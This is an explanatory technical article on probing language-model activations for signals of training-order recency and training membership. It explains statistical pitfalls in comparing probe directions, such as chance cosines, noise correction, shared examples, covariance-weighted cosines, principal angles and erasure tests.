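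Next they trained the six-stage model on one of the earlier groups again, as a seventh stage. That group moved to the recent end, so the axis does not reflect the time of first exposure. It could reflect recency, but it could also reflect the amount of training, because the repeated group had received ten passes and the others five.

In another experiment, the model trained on one stage for 15 passes instead of 5. That stage's average moved further towards the recent end, although its place in the sequence was the same, so recency alone can't explain the shift. The amount of training can't explain everything either, because the stages stayed in order even when an early one had three times as many passes as the last. Krasheninnikov and colleagues predict, but have not shown, that a larger imbalance, such as 30 passes followed by a stage of 3, would reverse the order.

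A fading trace explains all of this, because extra passes strengthen it and later training weakens it. It explains a side effect of the seventh stage less well. When the model trained again on stage 4, for example, stages 5 and 6 sometimes moved along with it and swapped places, although neither the number of passes over the people in those stages nor their order had changed. The repeated training may have moved the weights partway back to where they were after stage 4, when stage 5 was the nearer of the two.

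The hardest result to explain came after the model was trained for 30 more passes over all six groups shuffled together. Every group was then equally recent and had received 35 passes. If the signal reflected recency, amount of training or a fading trace, the first and last stages should have become indistinguishable. Yet new probes could still separate them with about 63% accuracy, down from over 90%. With the natural aliases, accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%.

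Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider whether the axis might reflect the average time of all exposures to a person. If we count time in passes over a single group, the average exposure to stage 1 is 25 passes earlier than the average exposure to stage 6 before the mixing begins. Each mixed pass adds one exposure at about the same time for everybody, so after $n$ of them the gap is

$$\frac{5 \times 25}{5 + n}.$$

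It falls to 11.4 after 6 mixed passes and to 3.6 after 30. On this interpretation, accuracy should also have kept falling, but it stayed mostly flat after the first few passes, so they doubt this interpretation too. They suggest that training doesn't remove the distinction because it does no harm. On that view, the distinction that remains after mixing is left over from the path the weights took during training, and no longer tracks when or how often the model trained on someone.

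In one experiment, the probes did equally well when the model was trained once on 20 different sentences per person instead of five times on the same 4, so the signal does not depend on repeating the same text. In another, mixed training erased the weak signal for exact training questions but not the signal about people. The lasting signal therefore seems to reflect which people the model saw in training rather than which particular questions.

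### Checks against simpler explanations

The probes scored 50% on a model without any fine-tuning, when the labels were random, and on a model that had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start. The last check is the most informative because that model had trained on the same people, but not in stages. It also means that an ordinary fine-tuning run on one shuffled dataset should not produce a detectable difference between examples seen earlier and those seen later.

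The basic finding held in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, fine-tuned with LoRA, probes separated the first and last stages with about 85% accuracy.

Activation size could be part of the explanation. In a model trained in only two stages, activations for the more recent group were about 4.5% larger at the last token, one of the positions where probes work best. But at an earlier token, activations were the same size for both groups, and a probe still reached about 70% accuracy.

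To test this and other simple explanations, Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched the two groups on six statistics of the activations, including their norm and largest value, and separately on seven statistics of the model's output, including its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They divided the range of each statistic into bins and discarded people until every combination of bins held equal numbers from both groups. They then compared a probe fitted to the matched data with one fitted to a random sample of the same size. The probe fitted to the matched data was less accurate at only two of the last ten token positions.

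Matching on the activation statistics has limits, because coarse bins don't remove all the differences and using finer bins reduces the number of examples. At the last token, matching left 3,958 examples with 5 bins per statistic but only 14 with 65 bins, which is too few to compare two fitted probes meaningfully.

They also generated 20 continuations from each position and matched the groups on how uncertain and varied the continuations were. At most positions, this matching lowered accuracy by several percentage points, so the model's confidence probably explains part of the signal, but far from all of it.

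A more serious gap is that a probe could separate the groups by how well the model remembers them, since by the end of stage 6 it may have forgotten many of the facts about the stage 1 people. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that differences in loss do not explain the signal, but the statistics they list describe the test question and its continuations, not whether the model can still answer the four questions it trained on for each person. The signal's survival after mixed training counts against forgetting as the explanation, since 30 more passes should have restored most of the lost facts. Measuring recall for each group would show how much it contributes.

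### Fine-tuning the model to name the stage

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also fine-tuned a two-stage model to answer the question "Which training stage is this [alias] from?" with A or B. On aliases left out of this extra training, where memorised labels would not help, it was right 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency*, an earlier workshop version of the study, reports about 90% accuracy for probes in a two-stage model, so the model identified the stage somewhat less accurately than the probes did.

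This shows that the information can reach the output once training rewards it. It doesn't show that the model could already report the stage, because the extra training changed the weights and may have built the connection between the signal and the answer. The extra training resembles fitting a probe that uses the whole network as its classifier. Asking the original two-stage model would not be a fair test, since it had never been taught what A and B meant. A better test would put a few labelled aliases in the prompt and keep the weights fixed.

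### From aliases to ordinary text

Several features of these experiments probably make the signal stronger than it would be elsewhere. The aliases have no earlier history, all the training on a person falls within one block, and the blocks do not overlap. In ordinary text, the same people and subjects recur throughout. Making the data only slightly more natural lowered accuracy from over 90% to about 80%.

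There are nevertheless general reasons to expect the order of training to leave a trace. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the loss on two sources of text at the starting weights $\theta_0$, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the matrices of second derivatives. A step on A with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$, which changes B's gradient to about $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. After a step on B as well, the weights are

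$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta_0 - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A.$$

Training in the opposite order gives the same expression, except that the last term is $\eta^2 H_A g_B$. The two models therefore differ by about $\eta^2(H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$, even though they trained on the same data.

*Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) used this difference to tell which of two models was trained in which order. The method was right in 92% of cases across four language models, with sources such as news, code and legal text. However, it needs both models and both sources, and it applies to whole sources rather than single texts. The trace also weakened with further training. The result makes it more plausible that the order of training on ordinary text has an effect, but it concerns weights and does not establish a direction in activations.

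Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the best-controlled evidence for single documents in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They compared the resulting model with the published one, which had trained on the same data without the insertions. They measured how much more probable each document had become, but did not examine activations.

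The number of exposures had a large and regular effect. A single exposure raised the probability of new documents on average, but even with the published model as a reference, the test detected only 3.8% of them at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. For scientific papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of insertions, and the test began to detect most papers somewhere between four and eight insertions.

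Documents from the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect, but in the final model the effect depended only weakly on when a document had appeared. This is probably because the learning rate fell during training, so early documents caused larger changes that had longer to fade, while late ones caused smaller changes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, which removes this offset and favours a strong signal of recency.

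Older work on pre-training supports the same conclusion for exact recall. *Pythia* (2023) found that sequences the model could recite were spread about evenly through training. Timing can still affect how well a model predicts its training data. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested finished models on their own training batches and found that placing high-quality data at the points in training where this loss was lowest improved the models.

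The effect of repetition also appears in fine-tuning on ordinary text. *JUMP* (2026) tested membership in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. The test's AUROC was 0.53 after one pass over the data, 0.73 after two, and 0.90 for checkpoints selected from runs of up to four passes. These scores also come from the model's losses. For activations, Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models linearly encode how often a subject and an object occur in pre-training data.

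The amount of training therefore seems likely to affect the signal for ordinary text as well as for aliases. A strong recency signal is more doubtful, especially where developers shuffle the data and lower the learning rate towards the end of training. It is most likely to appear when they fine-tune a model in separate stages on distinct material, as the hospital would if it added each year's letters in turn.

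## How is orthogonality or alignment between two directions measured?

Suppose a researcher has fitted two directions at the same layer and token of the fine-tuned model. One separates members from non-members. The other is a known-entity direction, which separates people whose birth city the model can recall from people whose birth city it can't. To find out whether these are really one direction, researchers usually start with the *cosine* of the angle between them:

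$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Two vectors are *orthogonal*, or at right angles, when the cosine of the angle between them is 0, and they point in opposite directions when it is −1. Two noisy estimates of a single direction can have a cosine near 0, and so can two directions that rank texts almost identically. A cosine near 0 is therefore not enough to show that a model represents two properties separately, though researchers often interpret it as evidence of this.

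### How large a cosine can chance produce?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly orthogonal. Let $a$ point along the first axis and let $b$ be a random unit vector. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of $b$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine has a mean of 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt d$, which is about 0.022 for $d$ = 2,048 and 0.016 for $d$ = 4,096. In the larger space, 95% of random pairs are between 88 and 92 degrees apart.

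This standard assumes that every direction is equally likely, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. It can therefore overstate the evidence for alignment, as when it places a cosine of 0.10 in 4,096 dimensions more than six standard deviations from zero. A difference of means fitted to meaningless labels consists of chance differences, which are largest where the activations vary most. Two such vectors are dominated by the same few coordinates, so they can easily have a large cosine by chance.

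If the activations have variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ along independent axes, the standard deviation of the cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

For example, suppose 10 of the 4,096 coordinates have a variance of 400 and the rest have a variance of 1. The effective number of dimensions is then only about 41. The standard deviation of the cosine is 0.16, ten times the value for random vectors, so a cosine of 0.10 would be unremarkable.

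To measure this spread, researchers can keep the known-entity direction fixed and repeatedly shuffle the membership labels, refit the membership direction and record the cosine. The spread also depends on the known-entity direction. In the example, the shuffled cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.22 if that direction lies along one of the ten noisy coordinates, and 0.01 if it lies along a quiet one.

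Shuffling the labels shows how much overlap noise alone would produce, but directions for real properties can overlap even when the properties have little to do with each other. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) gives many examples, using directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. Language models wrote 1,000 stories expressing each side of a pair, and the difference between the two sides' average activations gave the direction. Random sets of these directions had an average cosine of about 0.07. In Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, the full set of directions behaved as though it were spread over about 10.3 dimensions, which implies a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{10.3}$, or 0.31, ignoring the sign.

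Many of these pairs contrast something good with something bad, which helps explain the overlap. For the biographies, better comparisons would be the direction for whether a person studied a science and the direction for whether they worked for an insurer. If the membership direction is no closer to the known-entity direction than to these, the cosine between membership and known-entity is weak evidence of a special connection.

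### The best match among thousands

The reference value for a cosine also depends on how the researcher selected that cosine. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B with LoRA and trained sparse autoencoders on the changes the adapter made to the model's activations. For each feature in these autoencoders, Prasanth K found the feature with the highest cosine in existing autoencoders for the original model. Each dictionary had 16,384 features in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The highest cosines averaged about 0.071. The paper compares this average with the value of about 0 expected for random vectors and infers that the alignment is weak.

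Each of these values is the highest of 16,384 cosines, so even a random vector would score above zero. The cosine between two random vectors has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or 0.0167, and the largest of 16,384 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 4 standard deviations above the mean. A random vector's best match would therefore have a cosine of about 0.066. The medians that Prasanth K reports range from 0.0655 to 0.0671, so a typical adapter feature is no closer to the original features than a random vector would be. The mean cosine is slightly higher than the median because a few features, between 0.2% and 0.6%, have much better matches, with cosines of at least 0.3.

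Cosines of about 0.066 do not necessarily show that the adapter's features are new. Sparse autoencoders often contain features that are hardly ever active during training, and these would also produce such cosines because they would stay close to their random starting directions.

### Noise can make one direction look like two

Noise can also make two directions look less aligned than they are. An estimated direction is the true direction plus a random error, and in thousands of dimensions the errors of two separate estimates are nearly orthogonal. The errors make both vectors longer but add little to their dot product, so the cosine shrinks.

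The split-half cosine, the agreement between two estimates of one direction from separate halves of the data, shows how much it shrinks. If the true direction has squared length $s^2$ and the error in each half has squared length $v$, the split-half cosine is about

$$r=\frac{s^2}{s^2+v}.$$

Using all the data halves $v$, which gives the full estimate a *reliability* of

$$\rho=\frac{s^2}{s^2+v/2}=\frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

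The observed cosine between two different directions is then roughly the true cosine multiplied by $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$. To estimate the true cosine, we divide by that factor:

$$\cos_{\text{true}}\approx\frac{\cos_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}.$$

Suppose the membership direction and the known-entity direction each have a split-half cosine of 0.10, and the full estimates have a cosine of 0.06 with each other. The reliability of each is 0.2/1.1, or 0.18, so the corrected cosine is 0.06/0.18, or about 0.33. The angle between the true directions is therefore more likely to be about 71 degrees than the 87 degrees implied by the uncorrected cosine. Even if the true directions were identical, the observed cosine would be only about 0.18, so 0.06 should be compared with 0.18 rather than with 1.

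A direction can be real and still have a tiny split-half cosine. When noise is equal in all directions, *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) gives the expected value as

$$\frac{1}{1+4/\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{n\,\rho_s^2}{d},$$

where $n$ is the number of texts in each group before the split and $\rho_s$ is the distance between the true group averages, divided by the standard deviation in each coordinate. In the earlier example of a weak signal, with 800 people in each group, 4,096 dimensions and a true AUROC of 0.64, $\kappa$ is about 0.05 and the split-half cosine is 0.012. Chance alone varies by more than that. Raising the split-half cosine to 0.10 would take about 7,300 people in each group, and raising it to 0.5 would take about 65,500.

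Strong signals need far less data, but a direction can still classify accurately before its estimate is stable. In Scherbakov and colleagues' experiments, directions estimated from eight stories on each side separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two independent estimates of the same direction had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the AUROC was 0.985 to 0.997 and the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. The formula for $r$ predicts almost exactly this improvement. Sixteen times as much data divides $v$ by 16, so a cosine of 0.43 should rise to 0.92.

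The eight-story estimates have a split-half cosine of 0.43 but still classify well, because each has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.43}$, or 0.66, with the true direction. If noise is equal in all directions, each estimate keeps 66% of the gap between the two groups' scores. A gap of 3 standard deviations shrinks to 2, and the AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.92. Someone who saw the two estimates under different names might conclude from their cosine of 0.43 that they represented mostly different concepts.

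This is a problem for the claim in *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) that language models use independent subspaces for different kinds of correctness. The paper estimates directions separating correct answers from wrong ones on three benchmarks, which test school science (ARC), biology (part of MMLU) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). In five models, most cosines between directions from different benchmarks were below 0.17, but the estimates used about 50 questions per benchmark.

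Their figures allow a rough estimate of the noise. For each ARC direction, they report the ratio $R$ of its length to the average per-coordinate standard deviation across questions. With $N$ questions, random error should make up roughly $d/(NR^2)$ of the direction's squared length. For Llama-3.1-8B, where $d$ = 4,096, $N$ = 50 and $R$ = 11.2, that is 65%, which leaves a reliability of 0.35. This model had the clearest separation, with no cosine above 0.10. If the other two directions are equally noisy, a measured cosine of 0.10 corresponds to a true cosine of about 0.29. The estimate is uncertain, because doubling the number of questions for two smaller models reduced $R$ by less than this calculation predicts.

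The MMLU estimates were probably even worse. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the direction from ARC beat the model's ordinary answers to MMLU biology questions by 20 percentage points, while the direction from MMLU itself gave no improvement. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to MMLU's small validation sets, which have 10 to 30 examples per subject. A low cosine with such a poor estimate is weak evidence that the two kinds of correctness are independent.

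The correction for noise fails when the estimated reliability is near zero, and the only remedy is more data. If the split-half cosines were 0.02 instead of 0.10, the reliability would be 0.039, and the same observed cosine of 0.06 would give a corrected value of 1.5, which is impossible because a cosine can't exceed 1. *Measured or Real?* (2026), which studies this correction for measurements taken from models, also finds that it fails when the estimated reliability is near zero.

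Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a cosine of 0.53 between probes from two training runs. By the same reasoning, the two runs could have produced exactly the same direction if each run's probe had a reliability of about 0.53.

### Shared examples can make noise look like alignment

The correction assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent, which is false if the researcher fits both directions to the same people. Suppose the activations at some layer contain no information about membership or recall. The model names the right birth city for 640 of 800 members and guesses it for 160 of 800 non-members. The "member" and "recalled" labels then agree for 80% of people and disagree for 20%. Each person's random deviation contributes to both directions, with the same sign when the labels agree and opposite signs when they disagree. The expected cosine is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 =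 0.6, even though both directions are entirely noise.

Shuffling the membership labels would not expose this, because it also destroys the agreement between the two sets of labels. Fitting one direction to half of the people and the other direction to the remaining half solves the problem. Scherbakov and colleagues used this kind of split to test whether similar concepts had different directions. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the direction for warmth and coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy and indifference. They measured each concept's cosine with its nearest neighbour across separate halves of the stories, so that shared noise could not inflate it. For every concept in three models, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimation error, so with enough data, even two directions with a cosine above 0.9 can be measurably different.

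Two directions may align partly because they are calculated from some of the same examples. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied three kinds of wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to medical questions. Each direction was the average activation for correct answers minus the average for one kind of error, and the average cosine between pairs of these directions was 0.82. To test whether the shared correct answers contributed to this similarity, Liu calculated the difference between two kinds of error, which involves no correct answers. Its cosine with the direction for correctness was 0.86, so the shared correct answers do not seem to explain the alignment.

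Taking the two measurements on separate people does not remove any noise that comes from the training run itself. *Measured or Real?* recommends taking them from runs with different random seeds, but a cosine between runs is meaningful only if the coordinates mean the same thing in both. Networks trained from scratch don't meet this condition, though two fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint should come much closer.

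Even when the two directions are computed from separate people, they can overlap because the model recalls members more often than non-members. Suppose training on a person shifts the activation by a vector $m$, and recalling their birth city shifts it by a vector $f$ of equal length at right angles to $m$. If the model recalls the city for 80% of members and 20% of non-members, the difference of means is $m+0.6f$ for membership and $f+0.6m$ for recall. The cosine between these is 1.2/1.36, or 0.88, even though $m$ and $f$ are orthogonal. To remove this overlap, the researcher can compare members with non-members among people whose birth city the model gets right, do the same among the others, and average the two differences, which gives $m$.

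### Orthogonal directions can give the same scores

The cosine between two directions doesn't depend on the activations projected onto them, so orthogonal directions can produce highly correlated scores. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, $x$ and $y$, with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Their scores are $x+y$ and $x-y$, which both depend mostly on $x$ because it varies much more than $y$. The scores have a covariance of 100 − 1 = 99 and each has a variance of 101, so their correlation is 99/101, or about 0.98.

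Nearly parallel directions can also have uncorrelated scores. The directions (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have a cosine of 0.98. If $x$ has variance 100 and $y$ has variance 1, their scores, $x+10y$ and $-x+10y$, have a covariance of −100 + 100 = 0.

The *covariance-weighted cosine* takes the spread of the activations into account:

$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b)=\frac{a^\top\Sigma\,b}{\sqrt{(a^\top\Sigma\,a)(b^\top\Sigma\,b)}},$$

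where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the correlation between the two scores across texts. The ordinary cosine measures whether two vectors point the same way, while this one measures whether they rank texts the same way. If activations varied equally in all directions, the two would be identical.

The choice of covariance matrix affects the measured alignment. Suppose there are equal numbers of members and non-members, and two scores are uncorrelated within each group, but members average one standard deviation higher on both. Across all the texts, the correlation is 0.2 because both scores detect membership. The within-group covariance matrix removes this contribution and shows whether the scores also agree among texts with the same label.

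Two orthogonal directions can detect the same property equally well. In the two-coordinate example, suppose members exceed non-members by 10 in the first coordinate and do not differ in the second. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) then both have an AUROC of 0.76. Their orthogonality is not evidence that the model represents membership twice.

The formula used to fit directions may affect how closely aligned they appear. Liu compared differences of means with the weights of trained probes for three kinds of wrong answers. The two methods classified the errors about equally well, with accuracies of 51.5% and 51.2%. For the differences of means, the average cosine between different kinds of error was 0.82. The paper also gives cosines of 0.23 to 0.54 for the probe weights, which probably measure the same comparison. If so, the errors seem nearly aligned by one method and much less aligned by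 the other, with the same model and the same answers.

Liu also compared the direction for one kind of error on medical questions with the direction for the same kind of error on science questions. The cosine between them was 0.44 in all 4,096 dimensions. It rose to 0.87 when Liu projected both onto the three directions in which the medical activations varied most, and to 0.97 with ten such directions. Liu concludes that noise in the other dimensions had hidden a shared signal.

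The figure for three dimensions is weak evidence, because the cosine between two random directions in that space is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1 and therefore exceeds 0.87 in absolute value 13% of the time. The three-dimensional figure was also lower at neighbouring layers, 0.67 at layer 16 and 0.65 at layer 17. The figure for ten dimensions is much harder to attribute to chance. A split-half cosine in the full space would show more directly whether 0.44 was low because of noise.

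### Transferring one probe to the other's labels

In a *transfer test*, the researcher fits a probe to one property and measures how well the probe's scores predict another. If the known-entity direction separates members from non-members almost as well as the membership direction does, it contains most of the same usable information, regardless of the angle between the two directions.

Under simple assumptions, the covariance-weighted cosine determines the result. Let $b$ be the ideal linear discriminant for membership, and let $d'_b$ be the gap it produces between the average scores of members and non-members, in standard deviations. If both groups have normally distributed activations with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, any other direction $a$ produces a gap of

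$$d'_a=d'_b\,\cos_\Sigma(a,b).$$

For example, an AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a gap of 1.19. If the known-entity direction has a covariance-weighted cosine of 0.5 with $b$, its gap is about 0.6 and its AUROC for membership is 0.66.

Transfer tests can also show whether two representations are opposites. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and told them how many times as costly a missed case of diabetes was as a false alarm, or the reverse. They then fitted a direction to changes in the cost of one kind of error and tested it on changes in the cost of the other. If the models represented the two costs as opposites, the direction should have ranked the second cost backwards, with an AUROC below 0.5. Instead, the AUROC was between 0.65 and 1.00. In Llama-3.1-70B,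 the activation changes for the two costs also had a high cosine, which fell only to around 0.8 in the later layers. The direction seems to have responded mainly to the size of the stated cost, regardless of which error the cost belonged to.

AUROC is a better measure than accuracy here because a cut-off chosen for one property may not work for another. If every score in the second dataset is 5 points higher, a fixed cut-off may classify everything as positive even though the ranking is perfect.

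The test data also have to keep the two properties apart. Return to the model that recalls 80% of members and 20% of non-members, and suppose a probe detects membership with an AUROC of 0.80 but contains no information about recall. Now pick a recalled person and an unrecalled one at random. In 64% of such pairs, only the recalled person is a member, in 4% only the other is, and in 32% both or neither are. The probe's AUROC for recall is therefore

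$$0.64\times0.80+0.04\times0.20+0.32\times0.50=0.68.$$

The probe seems to transfer because most of the people whose facts the model recalls are members. If the probe were tested only on members, including some whose facts the model recalls and some whose facts it doesn't, its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

Researchers can also compare two directions by adding each to a model's activations and comparing the outputs. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this to make models mention hints placed in their prompts. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three of four kinds of hint had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. But a vector built from a different benchmark affected the output similarly without aligning with the vectors from the other benchmarks. It came from an early layer, and cosines between vectors from different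 layers are hard to interpret because later layers transform what earlier ones have computed.

### Comparing subspaces

Some kinds of fact require a subspace instead of a single vector. If the biographies use 20 birth cities, the differences between the average activations for people born in each city span up to 19 dimensions, and this whole subspace represents the content of the answer. To compare it with the membership direction, researchers project the direction onto the subspace and divide the length of the projection by the original length. The result is the cosine of the smallest angle between the direction and the subspace. For a random vector in 4,096 dimensions, it would be about $\sqrt{19/4096}$, or 0.07, and this reference value rises with the dimension of the subspace.

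Two subspaces of several dimensions have several *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $Q_A^\top Q_B$. For example, two adjoining walls of a room have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees because they share the vertical line of the corner and are otherwise perpendicular.

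Prasanth K compared the 256 main directions of each adapter dictionary with those of the matching original dictionary. The mean principal angle was 73.7 degrees, 66% of the angles were above 70 degrees, and none was below 20. The paper presents this as rigorous confirmation that the subspaces are substantially separate.

But two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space would be slightly further apart. The squared cosines of their principal angles would average 256/3,584, or about 0.07. The mean angle would be about 77 degrees, with about three-quarters of the angles above 70 degrees and hardly any below 59. The adapter's main directions are therefore a little closer to the original ones than chance would predict. For subspaces of this size, an average angle in the seventies is not evidence that fine-tuning uses a new part of the space.

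### Erasing one direction and refitting the other probe

An *erasure test* measures how much evidence of membership remains after the researcher removes everything a linear probe could use to detect recall. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the researcher replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h'=h-(u\cdot h)\,u,$$

then fits a new membership probe to the edited activations. If its AUROC is unchanged, a linear probe can detect membership without the erased direction. If it falls to 0.5, the linear evidence of membership depended on that direction.

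Refitting the probe is essential, since an old probe may fail only because the edit removed the coordinate it relied on. The choice of $u$ matters just as much. In the two-coordinate example, erasing the probe direction (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), which detects membership equally well. Erasing the difference of means, (1, 0), leaves only the second coordinate, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. This works in general because removing the difference of means makes the averages of the two groups equal. To remove recall, the researcher should therefore erase the difference of means between recalled and unrecalled people, not the weights of a trained probe.

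Noise can make this test misleading in either of two ways, by suggesting independence or dependence that isn't there. If the estimate of the recall direction has a reliability of 0.18, erasing the estimated direction removes only about 18% of the squared length of the true difference between recalled and unrecalled people. A new membership probe can use the remaining difference, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that membership is independent of recall.

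Estimating the direction and testing the probe on the same data can produce the opposite error. When Liu removed the three directions for wrong answers, accuracy at telling the errors apart fell from 51.4% to 25.8%, below the 33.3% expected by chance, while removing random directions had no effect. The drop was due to overfitting, because accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points when Liu estimated the directions on one part of the data and tested their removal on another.

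Accuracy below chance is a typical sign of this mistake. Erasing the sample's differences of means makes the group averages exactly equal across the whole sample. If one group then has a higher average than the other in the part used to fit the new probe, it must have a lower average in the part used to test it, so the probe is fitted to a difference that is reversed in the test data.

A sound erasure test of membership and recall would therefore use three separate sets of people: one to estimate the recall direction, one to refit the membership probe, and one to test it. It would also compare the result with the effect of erasing a direction for a real but unrelated property, such as whether a person studied a science. Erasing a random direction is a weaker comparison because, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, it removes on average 1/4,096 of the variance and so almost never has an effect.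 If erasing the unrelated direction lowers the membership AUROC as much as erasing the recall direction does, the drop from erasing the recall direction is not evidence that membership and recall are connected.

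## Are membership and learned facts represented separately?

There appears to be no published measurement of the angle between a membership direction and a fact direction in the same fine-tuned model, controlling for both what the model was trained on and what it knows. The available evidence comes from experiments on related questions. The answer also depends on the kind of fact direction, because directions for known entities, true statements and particular answers could each overlap with membership for a different reason.

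### Known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched Google's Gemma 2 models for signs that a model recognises a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had the models complete statements about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

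They then looked at sparse autoencoder features at the last token of each name. They scored each feature by the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones. To find a general feature, they calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. The best features were in the middle layers. One of them activated on unfamiliar names such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

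These labels depend on recall, but a model usually recalls facts about a name because the name occurred in its training data. "Michael Jordan" is common in pre-training data and "Michael Joordan" is rare, so a feature that only tracked how often a name had occurred would also pass this test. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown entities were active more often on these titles, and the features for known entities less often. But the models had probably neither trained on these songs nor learned anything about them, so this result cannot separate exposure from recall. A better test would use names that are common in the training data but appear there without facts about the person, such as the name of a photographer credited under thousands of pictures.

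Fine-tuning may well shift the model's activations for new people along this existing direction. The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before Google fine-tuned it for chat. Yet when Ferrando and colleagues added the direction for unknown entities to the activations of the smaller chat model, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also refused to answer about a famous player. They infer that chat fine-tuning reused a mechanism from pre-training.

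If fine-tuning on biographies does the same, training on Ilse Tandy would move her activation towards those of known entities, and the membership direction would largely be the known-entity direction. A researcher could test this by using real celebrities and made-up names to fit a known-entity direction on the starting checkpoint, then scoring the 2,000 invented people with it after fine-tuning. A high AUROC for membership would show that the two directions overlap, but not whether the members' activations moved because the model had seen their biographies or because it could recall facts from them.

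### True and false statements

A truth direction could overlap with membership because both are related to probability. Training on a statement makes it more probable, and simple true statements are usually more probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned them. For translations of Spanish words, the correlation was 0.95. A direction fitted to such statements might respond to probable text, and would then give high scores to statements from the training data even if they were false.

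Negation breaks this link. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still considers France the most probable country, so the correlations for negated statements were −0.63 and −0.89. Probes trained only on affirmative statements also fail on negated ones. To explain this, Bürger and colleagues approximated the activation for each statement about topic $i$ as

$$\hat h = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

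where $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the topic. The number $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. They found $t_G$ and $t_P$ by least squares. In Llama 3 8B, the general truth direction $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, whether or not they contained "not". The other direction, $t_P$, ranked affirmative statements correctly and negated ones backwards.

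The coefficient of $t_P$ is the product $\tau p$. It is +1 for both "Paris is in France" (true, affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false, negated), and −1 for the same two sentences about Poland. The direction $t_P$ therefore indicates whether the city and country belong together, regardless of what the sentence claims. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that models might represent this kind of close association. It seems more likely than $t_G$ to overlap with membership, because training on Ilse Tandy's biography associates her name with Cork. The sentence "Ilse Marrow Tandy was not born in Cork" could help distinguish familiarity from truth, since it should score high on a direction for familiar pairs and low on a truth direction.

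Truth may also depend on training more directly. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In some sequences both attributes were correct, and in the others both were random. "True" therefore meant only that the attribute usually followed the subject in the training data. A model can predict the second attribute better if it detects whether the first is correct, and a linear truth direction emerged during training. Detecting falsehoods can help models predict real text too, because falsehoods tend to occur together. In a corpus of news articles, two events mentioned in the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were independent.

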